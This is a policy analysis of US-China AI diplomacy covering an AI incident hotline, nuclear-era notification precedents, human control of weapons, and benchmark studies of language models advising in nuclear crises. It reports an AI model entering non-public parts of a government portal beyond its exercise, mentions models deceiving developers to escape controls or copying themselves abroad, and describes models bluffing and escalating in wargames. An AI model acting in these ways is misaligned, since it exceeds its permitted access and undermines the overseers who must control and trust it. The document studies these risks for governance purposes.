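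But neither man commands soldiers, and if an AI system in a Chinese drone or an American warship behaved unexpectedly, the people who understood what had happened would be in the armed forces. Bessent would need to get a message from the Pentagon before he could pass it on. He Lifeng would have more difficulty, because the PLA does not answer to the ministries that a vice premier helps supervise. He might have to rely on the military's version of events, as the foreign ministry did in 2001.

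The defense officials' working group on crisis communications could take up the military questions, though public accounts of its November session do not mention AI. Alternatively, the presidents could ask defense officials to join the AI Dialogue. Unless one of these happens, Bessent can announce what Trump and Xi believe about military AI, but the negotiators below them will have little power to turn those beliefs into procedures.

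A tariff dispute could interrupt AI talks as easily as one interrupted drug cooperation in 2025. Bessent also negotiates on AI without full authority over export controls, the American policy that Beijing most wants to change, because they belong mainly to the Commerce Department. He had spoken publicly of differences over chip restrictions between his department and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick before playing them down in November.

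### The case for talking

Jeannette Chu, who handled export controls at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, supports the talks because of what the US can learn from them. She told an Asia Society event in July that they give Washington "visibility into where China is going" and into its successes and failures. If the US refused to talk, she said, it would find it harder to understand Chinese vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". By this reasoning, the talks are worth holding even if they never produce an agreement.

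One problem with Chu's argument is that Chinese officials can read it too. If Beijing thinks the Americans have come to look for weaknesses, it will send people who know little or say little. American officials would be just as careful. Talks will therefore reveal less than her argument implies, though they may still reveal something, because a government's questions show what it is worried about.

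The other main reason to talk is shared danger. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the Security Council on September 23 that "no leader, no company, and no nation can manage this alone". He proposed starting with a few agreements every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, another leading American developer, asked for fast, shared reporting of incidents. Both men have a commercial interest in the result. As Roytburg observed, a few rich companies could meet demanding safety rules more easily than their smaller rivals. Even so, biological weapons would be just as dangerous to China.

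Yuyuan Tantian made a more modest argument for exchanging information. It said that unless the governments report incidents, they will have no record of cases and will find it hard to see how the risks are changing. AI officials so far have mostly hypothetical incidents to discuss, unlike the maritime safety officers, who already have real encounters to argue about.

The Chinese account also reports that Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, said federal cooperation might be slow but his state could go first and build trust. Many leading American AI companies are based in California, so its rules could affect them directly. However, a state cannot negotiate over military systems or warn Beijing on behalf of the United States, and these tasks most need a national government.

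### The case against

The most serious objection to safety talks is that Beijing will use them to get the chip controls loosened. Roytburg listed looser controls among Xi's top requests for the September summit, and China had already raised the restrictions in Geneva. A Chinese negotiator could say that trust on safety requires fair access to technology. American officials who had come to value the talks might then be tempted to make concessions to keep them going, as they may have done with military contacts.

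So far there is little evidence to support this fear. Washington refused to discuss the controls in Geneva, tightened them afterward, and tightened them again in the week of the Shenzhen summit. The talks appear to have won China no relief. An American can also want both policies, as Amodei argued for stronger controls in early 2025 and for international cooperation on safety in 2026. The danger would grow if the governments included chips and safety in a single deal, as they did with tariffs and fentanyl.

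Verification is a harder problem. A government can watch a warship from a satellite, but a model is a file that a company can copy or alter inside an ordinary data center. Washington and Beijing could not easily check each other's promises to test a model before release. Amodei wants simple agreements first, then systems that would let governments verify each other's commitments. Neither government has announced any such system.

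An exchange of testing methods can be useful without verification, because each side can try what it learns on its own models. A promise to hold back a dangerous system is riskier without verification, because a government that keeps the promise falls behind if the other cheats. Bessent seemed to have this difference in mind when he warned that the two countries should "harbor no illusions" about each other. The United States would lose little from his proposal for Shenzhen if China did nothing in return.

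In the Caixin commentary *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2026) argued that the governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. That would turn Bessent's exchange of methods into a discussion of duties. It would also confront Trump's objection directly, because a duty to test is a guardrail for American companies as well as Chinese ones.

The talks may also substitute for action. Lyle Morris and Kyle Marcrum warned that new military hotlines could create false hope, and Trump's promise to leave AI where it is gives some reason to worry about the AI talks too. He can point to a dialogue while rejecting new rules, and Xi can call for human control without accepting outside checks on Chinese developers. The governments had not announced which incidents the new channel would cover or what a warning should contain.

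George Chen, a partner at the Washington consultancy The Asia Group, said while in Shenzhen for the summit that the two governments might want to start with farm trade, a relatively easy subject that would show results and build trust. He named AI and chip controls as contentious by comparison. By then, the trade officials had at least held the first meeting of their board, and had another planned for agriculture.

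## How would the AI incident channel work?

Each government has published one sentence about the AI incident channel. The White House wrote in September 2026 that the two countries "agreed to establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The Chinese State Council's sentence, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* also quotes, differs only in the name of the technology. The White House described the AI Dialogue as already established and the channel as still to be set up. By early December, neither government had announced that the channel was open.

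In November, Bessent said that each government would be able to warn the other swiftly when one of its own models was involved in a serious incident, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). This suggests that each government would be responsible for models from its own country, and that the channel would not be used for minor faults. But Bessent was giving a speech, and Chinese officials may have something broader in mind. Foreign Minister Wang Yi said the presidents had agreed to "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI", according to Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). Misuse would include crimes people commit with a model that is working as designed.

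| Question | Public position by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| What counts as an incident? | A "serious" one, according to Bessent; no definition |
| Who staffs the line? | Not announced |
| How fast must a warning come? | "Swiftly", in reports of Bessent's remarks; no deadline |
| What must the receiver do? | Not announced |
| Must companies first report to their own government? | Not part of the announcement; domestic rules are patchy |

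The US is unlikely to accept detailed obligations. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, wrote after the summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). He would probably object to a duty under international law to report incidents.

The question about companies may matter most, because a government can't warn others about an incident it doesn't know about. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", normally within 15 days. But the reports go to the state's emergency services office, and most of the triggers require actual harm. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) points out that even the theft of a model's weights, the file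 of numbers that makes it work, counts only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. The only trigger that doesn't require harm is a model deceiving its developer to escape controls.

President Trump ordered a voluntary framework for advanced models in June 2026, but the administration has kept the terms secret, according to the Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). China's 2025 national emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. Even so, in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, Karson and Koh consider both countries' reporting systems underdeveloped. They would build the channel anyway, because good domestic systems could take too long to develop.

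### Four older notification systems

Governments have built similar systems for other dangers. They differ mainly in who decides that a message is due.

| System | Trigger | Message | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| US-Soviet hotline (1963) | The leaders' own judgment | Free text by teletype | Dozens of uses, including in the 1967 Middle East war |
| Convention on early notification of nuclear accidents (1986) | A radioactive release that may cross a border and affect another country's safety | Time, place and type of accident, then updates | Wide membership, but no country admitted a 2017 release |
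| Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers (1987) | Events listed in agreements, such as missile launches | Standard forms sent between staffed offices | Tens of thousands of routine notices |
| US-China cybercrime hotline (2015) | Trouble with a request for help in a cybercrime case | Follow-up to the request; no published form | Set up in 2016; little public sign of use |

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the hotline memorandum on June 20, 1963, and the first teletype link opened on August 30, according to the Stanley Center (2020). Typed messages gave each side an exact text to translate and think about. Ruhl (2024) used the hotline as a model in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, published less than three weeks after the Geneva talks. A line between leaders makes sense for an AI incident that could start a war. Presidents generally don't understand computer logs, so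 a line for smaller incidents would need to connect people who do.

The 1986 convention was a response to the Chernobyl disaster, which Moscow admitted only after workers at a Swedish power plant detected the fallout. It requires a country to notify others promptly, directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency. The country can send the basic facts first, then the cause, the weather and the expected course of the release as it learns them. An AI channel could work the same way, so that nobody has to finish an investigation before sending the first warning.

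But the convention depends on governments reporting their own accidents. In the autumn of 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium, and no government reported an accident. Scientists traced the cloud to the southern Urals, but Russia denied responsibility. Russia's neighbors could at least measure the ruthenium, whereas there might be nothing comparable to detect if an AI model copied itself onto foreign servers.

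The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers rely less on a government's good faith. Duty officers in Washington and Moscow send a form whenever a listed event is due or has happened, and the two sides exchanged more than 25,000 notices under the New START arms treaty alone. This constant traffic keeps the staff in practice and makes a missing notice easy to spot. The link can also carry warnings about other dangers, as it did in October 2016, when the Obama administration used it to warn Moscow about interference in the American election. Politics has still partly disrupted the exchange. Russia stopped sending New START notices in 2023, though it said it would keep giving notice of missile launches under an older agreement.

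The cybercrime hotline is the closest precedent, since it involved the same two governments and a similar subject. Obama and Xi agreed on it in September 2015 so that officials could escalate problems with requests for information or assistance. It was designed for criminal cases that police were already discussing, and would have helped little with a sudden intrusion that looked like an attack. At the same summit, each government promised not to steal trade secrets through hacking to benefit its companies. Kimmel, in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, calls that promise short-lived and unenforceable, because it depended on intent and neither side trusted the other to judge it. An AI incident would also raise questions of intent that neither side trusts the other to judge.

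### Proposed thresholds and message formats

Karson and Koh, who work with the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group, offer the most detailed design for the US-China channel. They define an incident as a single event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behavior endangers life or property and calls for "an urgent large-scale response". Slow problems, such as a model's declining performance, would not count. The channel would handle only technical facts, and the two governments would deal with clearly hostile acts by either state through other channels.

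They suggest that the US State Department could run the American end, with technical help from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's main contact with advanced AI developers. China's foreign ministry could work with the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates AI. They prefer civilian offices because military channels are especially likely to be interrupted in a political dispute. They wrote before the September summit, and the choice of hosts now has to fit with talks led by the US Treasury and a Chinese vice premier.

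Gomez and colleagues set some of their thresholds much lower. Their framework, for international responses to AI incidents in general, is a sequence of eight tests:

1. Was AI a cause?
2. Does some rule exclude the case, as many do for military systems?
3. Did a model help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, did someone steal its weights, or did its developer lose control of it? Any of these triggers escalation at once, even without harm.
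4. Does the case share a root cause with other recent ones? If so, assessors judge them together.
5. Has harm occurred, and is it severe or catastrophic?
6. Does containing it require help from other countries?
7. Could irreversible damage in one country affect others?
8. Was it a near miss that exposed a fault other systems may share?

The answers lead to escalation, a lesser alert or no international action. When the researchers applied the framework to ten incidents, it produced five escalations, two alerts and three dismissals. They judged the results themselves, so the exercise is better evidence of how the rules work than of whether they are right. One of the dismissed cases concerned military AI targeting. If a US-China channel also excluded military incidents, as is usual, it would miss some of the incidents that the two countries have most reason to fear.

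The third test is based on a World Health Organization rule that members must always report certain diseases, such as smallpox, even if there is only a single case. The argument for a similar list in AI is strong, because a developer may know that its model's weights were stolen but be unable to see what the thief does with them, and by the time harm is visible it may be too late to help. With a short "always notify" list, a nervous official also wouldn't have to decide whether an event is too embarrassing to report.

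Beijing would probably want to narrow the list. A state television post in August called for separating "a genuine security threat" from "merely technological competition". The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank that wants an "AI red phone" for urgent warnings, accepts this distinction as a starting point and suggests a narrow definition that the two sides could expand. The theft of model weights may be the hardest case. The United States might see the spread of a dangerous capability, while China might see an American company asking for help to protect its lead.

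*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) describes a short form on which a company would report the events leading up to an incident, its effects, and what the company has done to limit the damage. Companies could use a 24-hour telephone line in an emergency. The proposal is modeled on the American nuclear industry, where power plants must report incidents to their regulator within one to 24 hours, depending on severity, and keep reporting as events unfold. Companies would send these reports to their own government, but the same form would work between governments with few changes. Karson and Koh would also draw on existing templates, including one from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

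A form works better if both sides have practiced using it. Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposes regular meetings modeled on the maritime safety talks under the MMCA. Officials would agree on definitions and notification procedures, exchange routine information, and review incidents afterward. The reviews could be especially useful because the side that received a warning could check whether it had been true.

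### If the Medicare portal had been Chinese

In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, an Australian government portal. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records, according to EconoTimes. The Australian government learned of the breach only in September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

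Suppose instead that the model had entered a statistics portal of China's national health insurance system, and that the AI incident channel was already open. The events in the steps below are hypothetical, but the laws and proposals mentioned are real.

1. **Detection.** OpenAI might notice the intrusion within hours, or find it in its records weeks later. The portal's own staff might notice first, and see only a series of strange requests from rented servers abroad.
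2. **Company reporting.** OpenAI's lawyers would ask whom they had to tell. SB 53 would probably not apply, because nobody had suffered harm, unless the model had also deceived OpenAI. The company could call CAISI the same day, but nothing in the California law would force it to.
3. **Government assessment.** American officials would need to know which model it was, whether it had stopped, and what it had reached. They would also have to make sure that no American intelligence agency was involved, and such an agency might be slow to answer. Then they would have to decide whether the event was serious enough. Under Karson and Koh's definition it would not be, since nothing called for an urgent large-scale response. Under the tests of Gomez and colleagues it might be, if officials concluded that OpenAI had lost control of the model.
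4. **The warning.** A good first message could be very short. It would give the time of the intrusion, the portal's name and the addresses of the servers, and explain that OpenAI had stopped the exercise. It would admit that the cause was still unknown, and promise another message within, say, 12 hours.
5. **Receipt.** A duty officer at the Cyberspace Administration would confirm that the message had arrived and ask the portal's staff to compare it with their own records. Confirming receipt should not require the party's approval, though a reply about who was to blame certainly would.
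6. **Judgment.** Chinese officials would decide whether to believe that it was an accident.

The portal's records could confirm the times, the addresses and the pages that the model opened, but not why it was there. An American spy agency might well want data on the health of China's population, and it might use a private company's servers to get it. Chinese officials also know that the White House works closely with the leading American developers, so they may not see much difference between a statement that a company's model was responsible and an admission that the US government was.

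The intrusion would look more like an accident if the model had made no effort to hide it. A model trying to complete an exercise might not bother, whereas a spy normally would. Evidence that the same model had broken into similar portals elsewhere would also help. Washington has little reason to attack the statistics service of a close ally, so an intrusion in Australia in the same month would make the American account considerably more believable.

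The warning would also be more credible if it came before the Chinese had found the intrusion, because a spy who hasn't been caught usually keeps quiet. After three months, which is how long the news took in Australia, it would look like an excuse. Chinese security officials who had found the intrusion in June might have spent the summer treating it as espionage, and the warning would have reached them in the month of Xi's visit to Washington.

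### Why a warning is hard to send and hard to believe

A helpful warning tells the other government what an American or Chinese model can do and where its developer's controls failed. It may also reveal a vulnerability in the receiver's network that the sender's spies would like to keep open. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests starting with limited technical exchanges that leave out sensitive details, according to EconoTimes. For instance, the sender could name the affected system but not the method of entry. But the receiver would often need the details the sender most wants to withhold to check whether the warning is true.

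A government that has attacked on purpose could also easily claim that an AI system acted alone, and the claim becomes more plausible each time a real accident makes the news. The Washington Times (2020) reported similar fears among American officials and specialists that new crisis lines with China could be used for deception. A false excuse would be harder to sustain if the sender had to hand over records quickly, answer questions from the other side's engineers and take part in a later review. A government that used the excuse too often would also stop being believed when it was true. After receiving a warning, the other side could reasonably delay retaliation while it investigates, without accepting the explanation.

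Attribution may take longer than the situation allows. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai describes an exchange in which one country's defensive AI responds automatically to suspicious activity, and the other country mistakes the response for an attack. According to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis*, leaders might have minutes to decide if an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network. Nobody could prove who was responsible in that time. The channel should let officials send the most honest message available, which would be that the operation was unauthorized or that their government was still investigating.

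Jiang wants a military hotline for this reason, while Karson and Koh want civilians in charge. Civilians seem better suited to the health portal example, since a call from a general would make a leak of statistics look more sinister than it was. But if the incident were in a nuclear command network, a civilian office might lose time finding someone who understood it. The US Nuclear Risk Reduction Center combines the two, with a State Department official as director and a senior military officer as deputy. The two governments could do something similar for AI, although Beijing might then be more tempted to suspend the whole channel over Taiwan.

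Openly released models don't fit the arrangement well. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download, alter and run it, and the developer cannot see or stop the copies. Under Bessent's formula, each government warns about "its" models. But if criminals in a third country altered a Chinese model and used it to attack American hospitals, the model would be Chinese only in origin. Beijing might not know about the attack, and the company that developed the model could truthfully say it no longer controlled the software.

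Washington might send most of the warnings through the channel. The leading American developers mostly run their best models on servers they control, so they can find out when one misbehaves, as OpenAI did. Chinese companies release many of their best models openly, so they would learn of fewer incidents. Washington might then suspect that Beijing was hiding incidents, even if Chinese officials were reporting everything they knew.

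For open models, the governments could instead share warnings about the danger itself, such as a newly discovered way to use a particular model to break into hospital systems. Each could then protect its own networks without anyone accepting blame. These dangers may be easier to discuss than accidents. Kimmel asked 13 experts, seven of them former American officials, to rate topics for AI talks with China by value and feasibility, and risks from non-state actors ranked near the top. The poll was small, and Kimmel knew most of the respondents, but the reasoning is sensible because neither government wants criminals to have such tools.

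## What has been agreed about human control of weapons, and are drones covered?

American and Chinese leaders have reached two understandings about human control of weapons. In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments published that statement. In Shenzhen in November 2026, according to Bessent, Trump and Xi agreed that a human must be involved before any major military operation. Neither understanding mentions drones, although the first autonomous machine an American or Chinese crew has to deal with at sea will probably be a drone.

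### Lima, November 2024

In the White House readout, Biden and Xi recognized a need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The Chinese readout, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), has the same wording. A short news item, Xinhua's *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024), adds "instead of AI", so there is little doubt that the two men wanted to rule out AI control of that decision.

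The readouts agree less on other points. In the American readout, the presidents also stressed that their countries should develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner" and address the risks of AI systems. The Chinese readout includes neither point. It mentions international cooperation and "AI for good for all" before turning to nuclear weapons. The published agreement therefore covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, and Beijing did not publicly endorse anything about the many other military uses of AI.

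Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters afterward that the two countries had never made such a statement before. In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), he also said he saw no imminent risk of anyone giving a machine control of nuclear weapons. He worried that, in the longer term, two nuclear powers with advanced AI might be unable to agree on anything about nuclear weapons or AI. "You need to start somewhere," he said, and human control was a simple principle to start with.

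A reporter asked Sullivan what had changed since China refused to join a document on military AI at a conference in Seoul that autumn. He left that for Beijing to explain. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* also reports that China had resisted nuclear arms talks of any kind for months. Beijing may have found a sentence about AI easier to accept than talks that would have raised the question of how many warheads it was building. Washington also made no new concession, since a Biden memorandum had set a similar rule for American forces a month earlier. Sullivan had no assurance that Trump would carry the agreement forward.

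### Shenzhen, November 2026

Bessent described the newer understanding to the television channel CNBC on November 20, the day after Trump met Xi. Lawder and Chiacu quote three versions of it from the same interview, in which "SI" stands for AI:

- "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes"
- SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions"
- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

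These promises are quite different. If the software in a patrol drone decides to follow an American destroyer, the version about "any military decisions" would require a person to be involved. The other two probably wouldn't, because following a ship isn't a major action. The version about launching an operation is the weakest, since it could allow a machine to run the operation once a person had started it. Bessent didn't define "major", so a single missile from one drone might not qualify, though it could easily start a crisis.

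No Chinese readout confirms any of this. In Xinhua's English account, Xi says the two countries should ensure that AI "always remains under human control", with no reference to weapons or military operations. Xinhua's longer Chinese account includes the same line. It also says Trump proposed more cooperation on farm products, energy and super intelligence, but includes nothing from him about armed forces.

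Xi's phrase is broad enough to include what Bessent described, and the Chinese accounts don't contradict him. Xi may have agreed to a remark of Trump's and Beijing saw no reason to publish it, or the two men may have spoken in general terms and Bessent made the result sound more definite than it was. In Lima, by contrast, both governments published the same words within a day. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, observed that neither side had explained how the agreement would work. The two governments also promised in Shenzhen to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability", which would be an obvious place to put the understanding in writing.

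### The three-power declaration

On the same day, Trump and Xi met Russian President Vladimir Putin, and the three issued a one-page statement, which Xinhua published as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). Its first three points concern reform of the United Nations, supplies of refined petroleum, and limits on the International Criminal Court. In the fourth, the leaders repeat that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", and promise "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the proliferation of nuclear weapons".

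The promise does not specify steps, participants or a date for a first meeting. According to the Arms Control Association, Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev first endorsed the sentence about nuclear war in 1985, and five nuclear powers, including all three at Shenzhen, affirmed it in January 2022. Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine shortly afterward, and Washington broke off its strategic stability talks with Moscow.

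The declaration does not mention AI or human control of weapons. This is a little surprising, because all three governments have said in some form that people will stay in control of nuclear decisions, so the sentence from Lima would have been easy to add. Adding it would also have brought Russia into an affirmation that so far only Washington and Beijing have made jointly.

Trump's comments that morning suggest the promised dialogue would be hard. He told Fox News that China was "going hot and heavy on building nuclear weapons", and that when he asked the Chinese to stop, they asked whether he would cut 2,000 of his own. He called that "a hard thing" for him. If that account is accurate, Beijing was still privately demanding the deep American cuts that Xi had left out of his public statement. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin conclude historic summit* (2026) reports that officials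 had low hopes of a major deal. One analyst in the article thought Putin had gained the most, by escaping pariah status.

### What could "a human involved" mean?

A military decision usually has several stages, and a machine can take over some while a person stays in charge of others. The table uses an imaginary case in which a warship's sensors detect something approaching fast.

| Stage | What an AI system might do | What a person might do | Do the two understandings apply? |
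|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Classify the object as a missile | Compare it with another sensor | Only under Bessent's broadest wording |
| Analysis | Estimate who fired it and why | Look for an innocent explanation | Only under Bessent's broadest wording |
| Recommendation | Rank the possible responses | Reject the list, or ask for an option it lacks | Only under Bessent's broadest wording |
| Decision | Prepare an order for signature | Give or refuse the order | Yes: Lima for nuclear use, Shenzhen for major operations |
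| Execution | Pick individual targets and time the attack | Watch, and call it off | Unclear |

The Lima sentence covers only one row of the table, the decision to use nuclear weapons. It does not mention the steps that inform that decision. An AI system could therefore detect an attack, identify the attacker and recommend a nuclear reply, and the president who then gave the order would have kept human control over the decision in the literal sense. American policy already went further on paper. The Pentagon's 2022 review of nuclear policy committed the United States to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing the president's decision and carrying it out, as well as for the decision itself.

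The decision row is also less reassuring than it looks. If a system proposes 60 targets an hour, a single officer reviewing them has at most a minute for each. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported, citing intelligence officers, that some of them had spent about 20 seconds on each person whom an AI system called Lavender marked as a target. Israel's military disputed the account. Although an officer working at that speed is involved in the decision and may be legally responsible for it, he can't check the evidence, and he will soon stop trying to if the machine has usually been right.

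A person is kept involved because they might say no. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system showed five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, doubted that the United States would start a war with so few, and he told his superiors it was a false alarm. He had some time, a reason to distrust the system, and knowledge from outside it. An officer with ten seconds to decide and no information beyond a high-confidence recommendation on a screen has none of these. A useful pledge would have to cover decision time and independent information, and neither understanding does.

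### Do AI advisers make crises worse?

Researchers have studied the recommendation stage more than any other, by asking large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to advise or play national leaders. Most of these studies find that the models escalate too readily, though the newer findings are more complicated.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested American and Chinese models on short written scenarios. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), models played the leaders of two nuclear powers against each other over many turns. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) summarizes an older wargame that influenced both studies.

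| Study | Models | Scenarios | Runs | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues, August 2026 | Eight, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3 | 151, of which 76 on nuclear escalation | Five per prompt; 380,560 answers | Models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23 percent of escalation answers |
| Payne, February 2026 | GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 3 Flash | Seven types of crisis | 21 games, 329 turns | No model ever gave way or withdrew |
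| Older wargame, as summarized in 2025 | Five | A simulated 14-day crisis with 27 possible actions | Not given in the summary | All were prone to sudden escalation |

In the study by Jensen and colleagues, most of the "nuclear" answers were threats. Two Chinese models, GLM and DeepSeek, threatened nuclear force in 22 and 20 percent of their answers, respectively. Gemini recommended actual nuclear use most often, but only 1.9 percent of the time, and it was also the model most likely to recommend no escalation. ERNIE gave the fewest nuclear answers and GLM the most, and both come from Chinese companies, so a model's country of origin is a poor guide to how it will behave.

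The more worrying result is that the models were inconsistent. The researchers put each question to each model five times, changing only the order of the options, and all five answers matched on just 43 percent of the escalation questions. A staff officer who asked once would get a clear recommendation with a short rationale, and could not tell that the same model might have advised something else a minute later. Asking five times takes little effort and would at least show the officer when the advice was unstable.

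The answers also depended on which country the model was advising. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when North Korea was the decision-maker. Three models chose them more often when the researchers added that the state's survival was at stake and that a nuclear strike was possible. A tense official would probably include similar statements when asking for advice.

Payne's games come closer to a real crisis because the two sides react to each other. On each turn, both models announced an intention and separately chose an action. This allowed them to bluff, which they did without prompting. Opponents responded to threats more often by escalating than by backing down. Under pressure, the models sometimes reduced the level of violence but never made a concession.

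Deadlines sharply changed how the models behaved. Claude won all its games against other models without a time limit, but only a third with one. GPT-5.2's win rate rose from zero to 75 percent. It had seemed passive in the open-ended games, but became willing to use strategic nuclear weapons when it would otherwise have lost at the deadline. Testing it only without time limits would have given a misleading picture of its behavior.

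Payne also built accidents into the games. The program occasionally replaced a model's chosen action with a more violent one, and only that model was informed that this was an accident. American and Chinese officials would face the same problem after a real accident, and the AI incident channel is supposed to ease it.

These studies have serious limits. The nuclear benchmark has no correct answers, and a threat that looks reckless might be sensible deterrence in some of its scenarios. A list of five options also leaves out much of what diplomats do, such as asking for a call or waiting a day for better information. Payne's games all ended with a winner, which may have made concessions look like losing. Jensen and colleagues cite a study in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese rather than English, so tests in English may be a poor guide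 to how a system would respond to Chinese officers consulting it in Chinese.

Most importantly, these simulations don't include a president, so they can't show whether a leader would follow the advice, ignore it or fire the person who brought it. They also test commercial models with simple instructions, while a defense ministry might train its own model and use it alongside human analysts. An earlier US-China wargame, also cited by Jensen and colleagues, did compare models with national security experts and found that the models could be more aggressive. That is a reason to keep the models' advice out of hurried decisions, though it doesn't predict what a government would do with the advice.

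### A promise that nobody can check

Neither government can verify that the other keeps a human involved. Satellite images show missile silos and the number of ships in port, but not whether a general or a program gave the order to fire, and the missile leaves the same wreckage in both cases. Inspectors would need access to command posts and their software, which are among the most secret things either country has. Even then, a technician could change the settings after the inspectors left. Records of who approved what would help, but the government that kept them could alter them.

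An unverified pledge can still be useful when both sides have their own reasons to keep it, and here they mostly do. No president wants a computer to start a nuclear war. The Chinese Communist Party has an even stronger interest in not letting a machine act alone, since it doesn't let a general answer a foreign phone call without clearance. The pledge is most believable for large, slow decisions such as whether to use nuclear weapons, and least believable when forces must react quickly. For example, if a ship has to stop dozens of incoming missiles or drones at once, a commander who insists on human approval might lose the ship.

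The pledge may also help American or Chinese officers who object to a new automated system, because they can point out that it conflicts with what their president promised. Negotiators can ask the other side what it counts as human involvement, how long its officers have to decide, and what they see on the screen. The answers might be false, but experts could compare them with what they know from exercises and equipment.

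A government that has promised always to involve a human will be embarrassed if it has to report that one of its weapons acted alone. The AI incident channel depends on such admissions. If either government treated every malfunction as a broken promise, the other would have a reason to say nothing or to claim falsely that an officer had given the order. The two governments could avoid this by agreeing in advance that an accident reported promptly does not count as a violation.

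### How the promise compares with published policy

The main American rule on human control of non-nuclear weapons is a Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons, revised in January 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a person to approve each shot. The directive permits autonomous weapons, which it defines as weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Senior officials must review many of these weapons before development and again before forces use them. Some are exempt, including certain supervised systems that defend ships and bases against sudden mass attacks.

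China supports a ban on fully autonomous lethal weapons but defines them very narrowly. In 2018 its diplomats told a UN meeting in Geneva that China wanted to ban the use of such weapons, though not their development. In a 2021 position paper on military AI, China called for keeping weapons under human control. But in a 2022 working paper, it reserved the word "unacceptable" for weapons that are lethal, operate without human intervention from start to finish, cannot be stopped once started, strike indiscriminately, and can learn to do things their makers did not expect. A weapon must meet all five criteria to fit this definition, so one that can be switched off is excluded.

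Both armed forces can therefore develop most of what they are likely to want. Bessent's mild version, about launching major operations, would require no change to either country's policy. His broad version, about any military decision that AI makes, would go well beyond the American directive, because a weapon that selects its own targets makes military decisions with no human involved at that moment. If Trump agreed to the broad version, the Pentagon would have to rewrite its rules. There was no sign that it was doing so, which suggests that the mild version is closer to what the two presidents meant.

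### Do the encounter rules cover drones?

The Rules of Behavior and the multilateral naval code both depend heavily on someone being aboard. Under both, crews are supposed to talk by radio and judge each other's intentions. The naval code's advice against shining lights into a bridge or cockpit serves no purpose when the ship or aircraft has no crew.

The law is also unclear on whether an uncrewed vessel counts as a warship. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea defines a warship partly by its crew, who must be under military discipline. A vessel that has never had a crew fits that definition badly, though a government can argue that its remote operators are its crew. This matters because other countries cannot legally board or seize a warship.

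Some duties carry over to drones. A remote pilot can keep a safe distance and answer a radio call relayed through the aircraft, although the signal is delayed and his cameras show him less than a window would. An autonomous boat could probably follow collision rules more consistently than a tired sailor. But if its link fails, or it is designed to stay silent, a captain who calls it will get no answer. He then has to guess whether it is broken, deliberately silent or about to ram his ship. If the other vessel had a crew, he could at least watch the people on deck through binoculars.

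### The glider of December 2016

China and the United States have already had one dispute over an uncrewed craft. On December 15, 2016, the USNS Bowditch, an American oceanographic survey ship, was recovering two underwater gliders about 50 nautical miles northwest of Subic Bay in the Philippines. These small, slow drones collect data, such as seawater temperature and saltiness, that help both weather forecasters and submarine crews. A Chinese navy ship that had been following the Bowditch lowered a boat and took one of the gliders out of the water.

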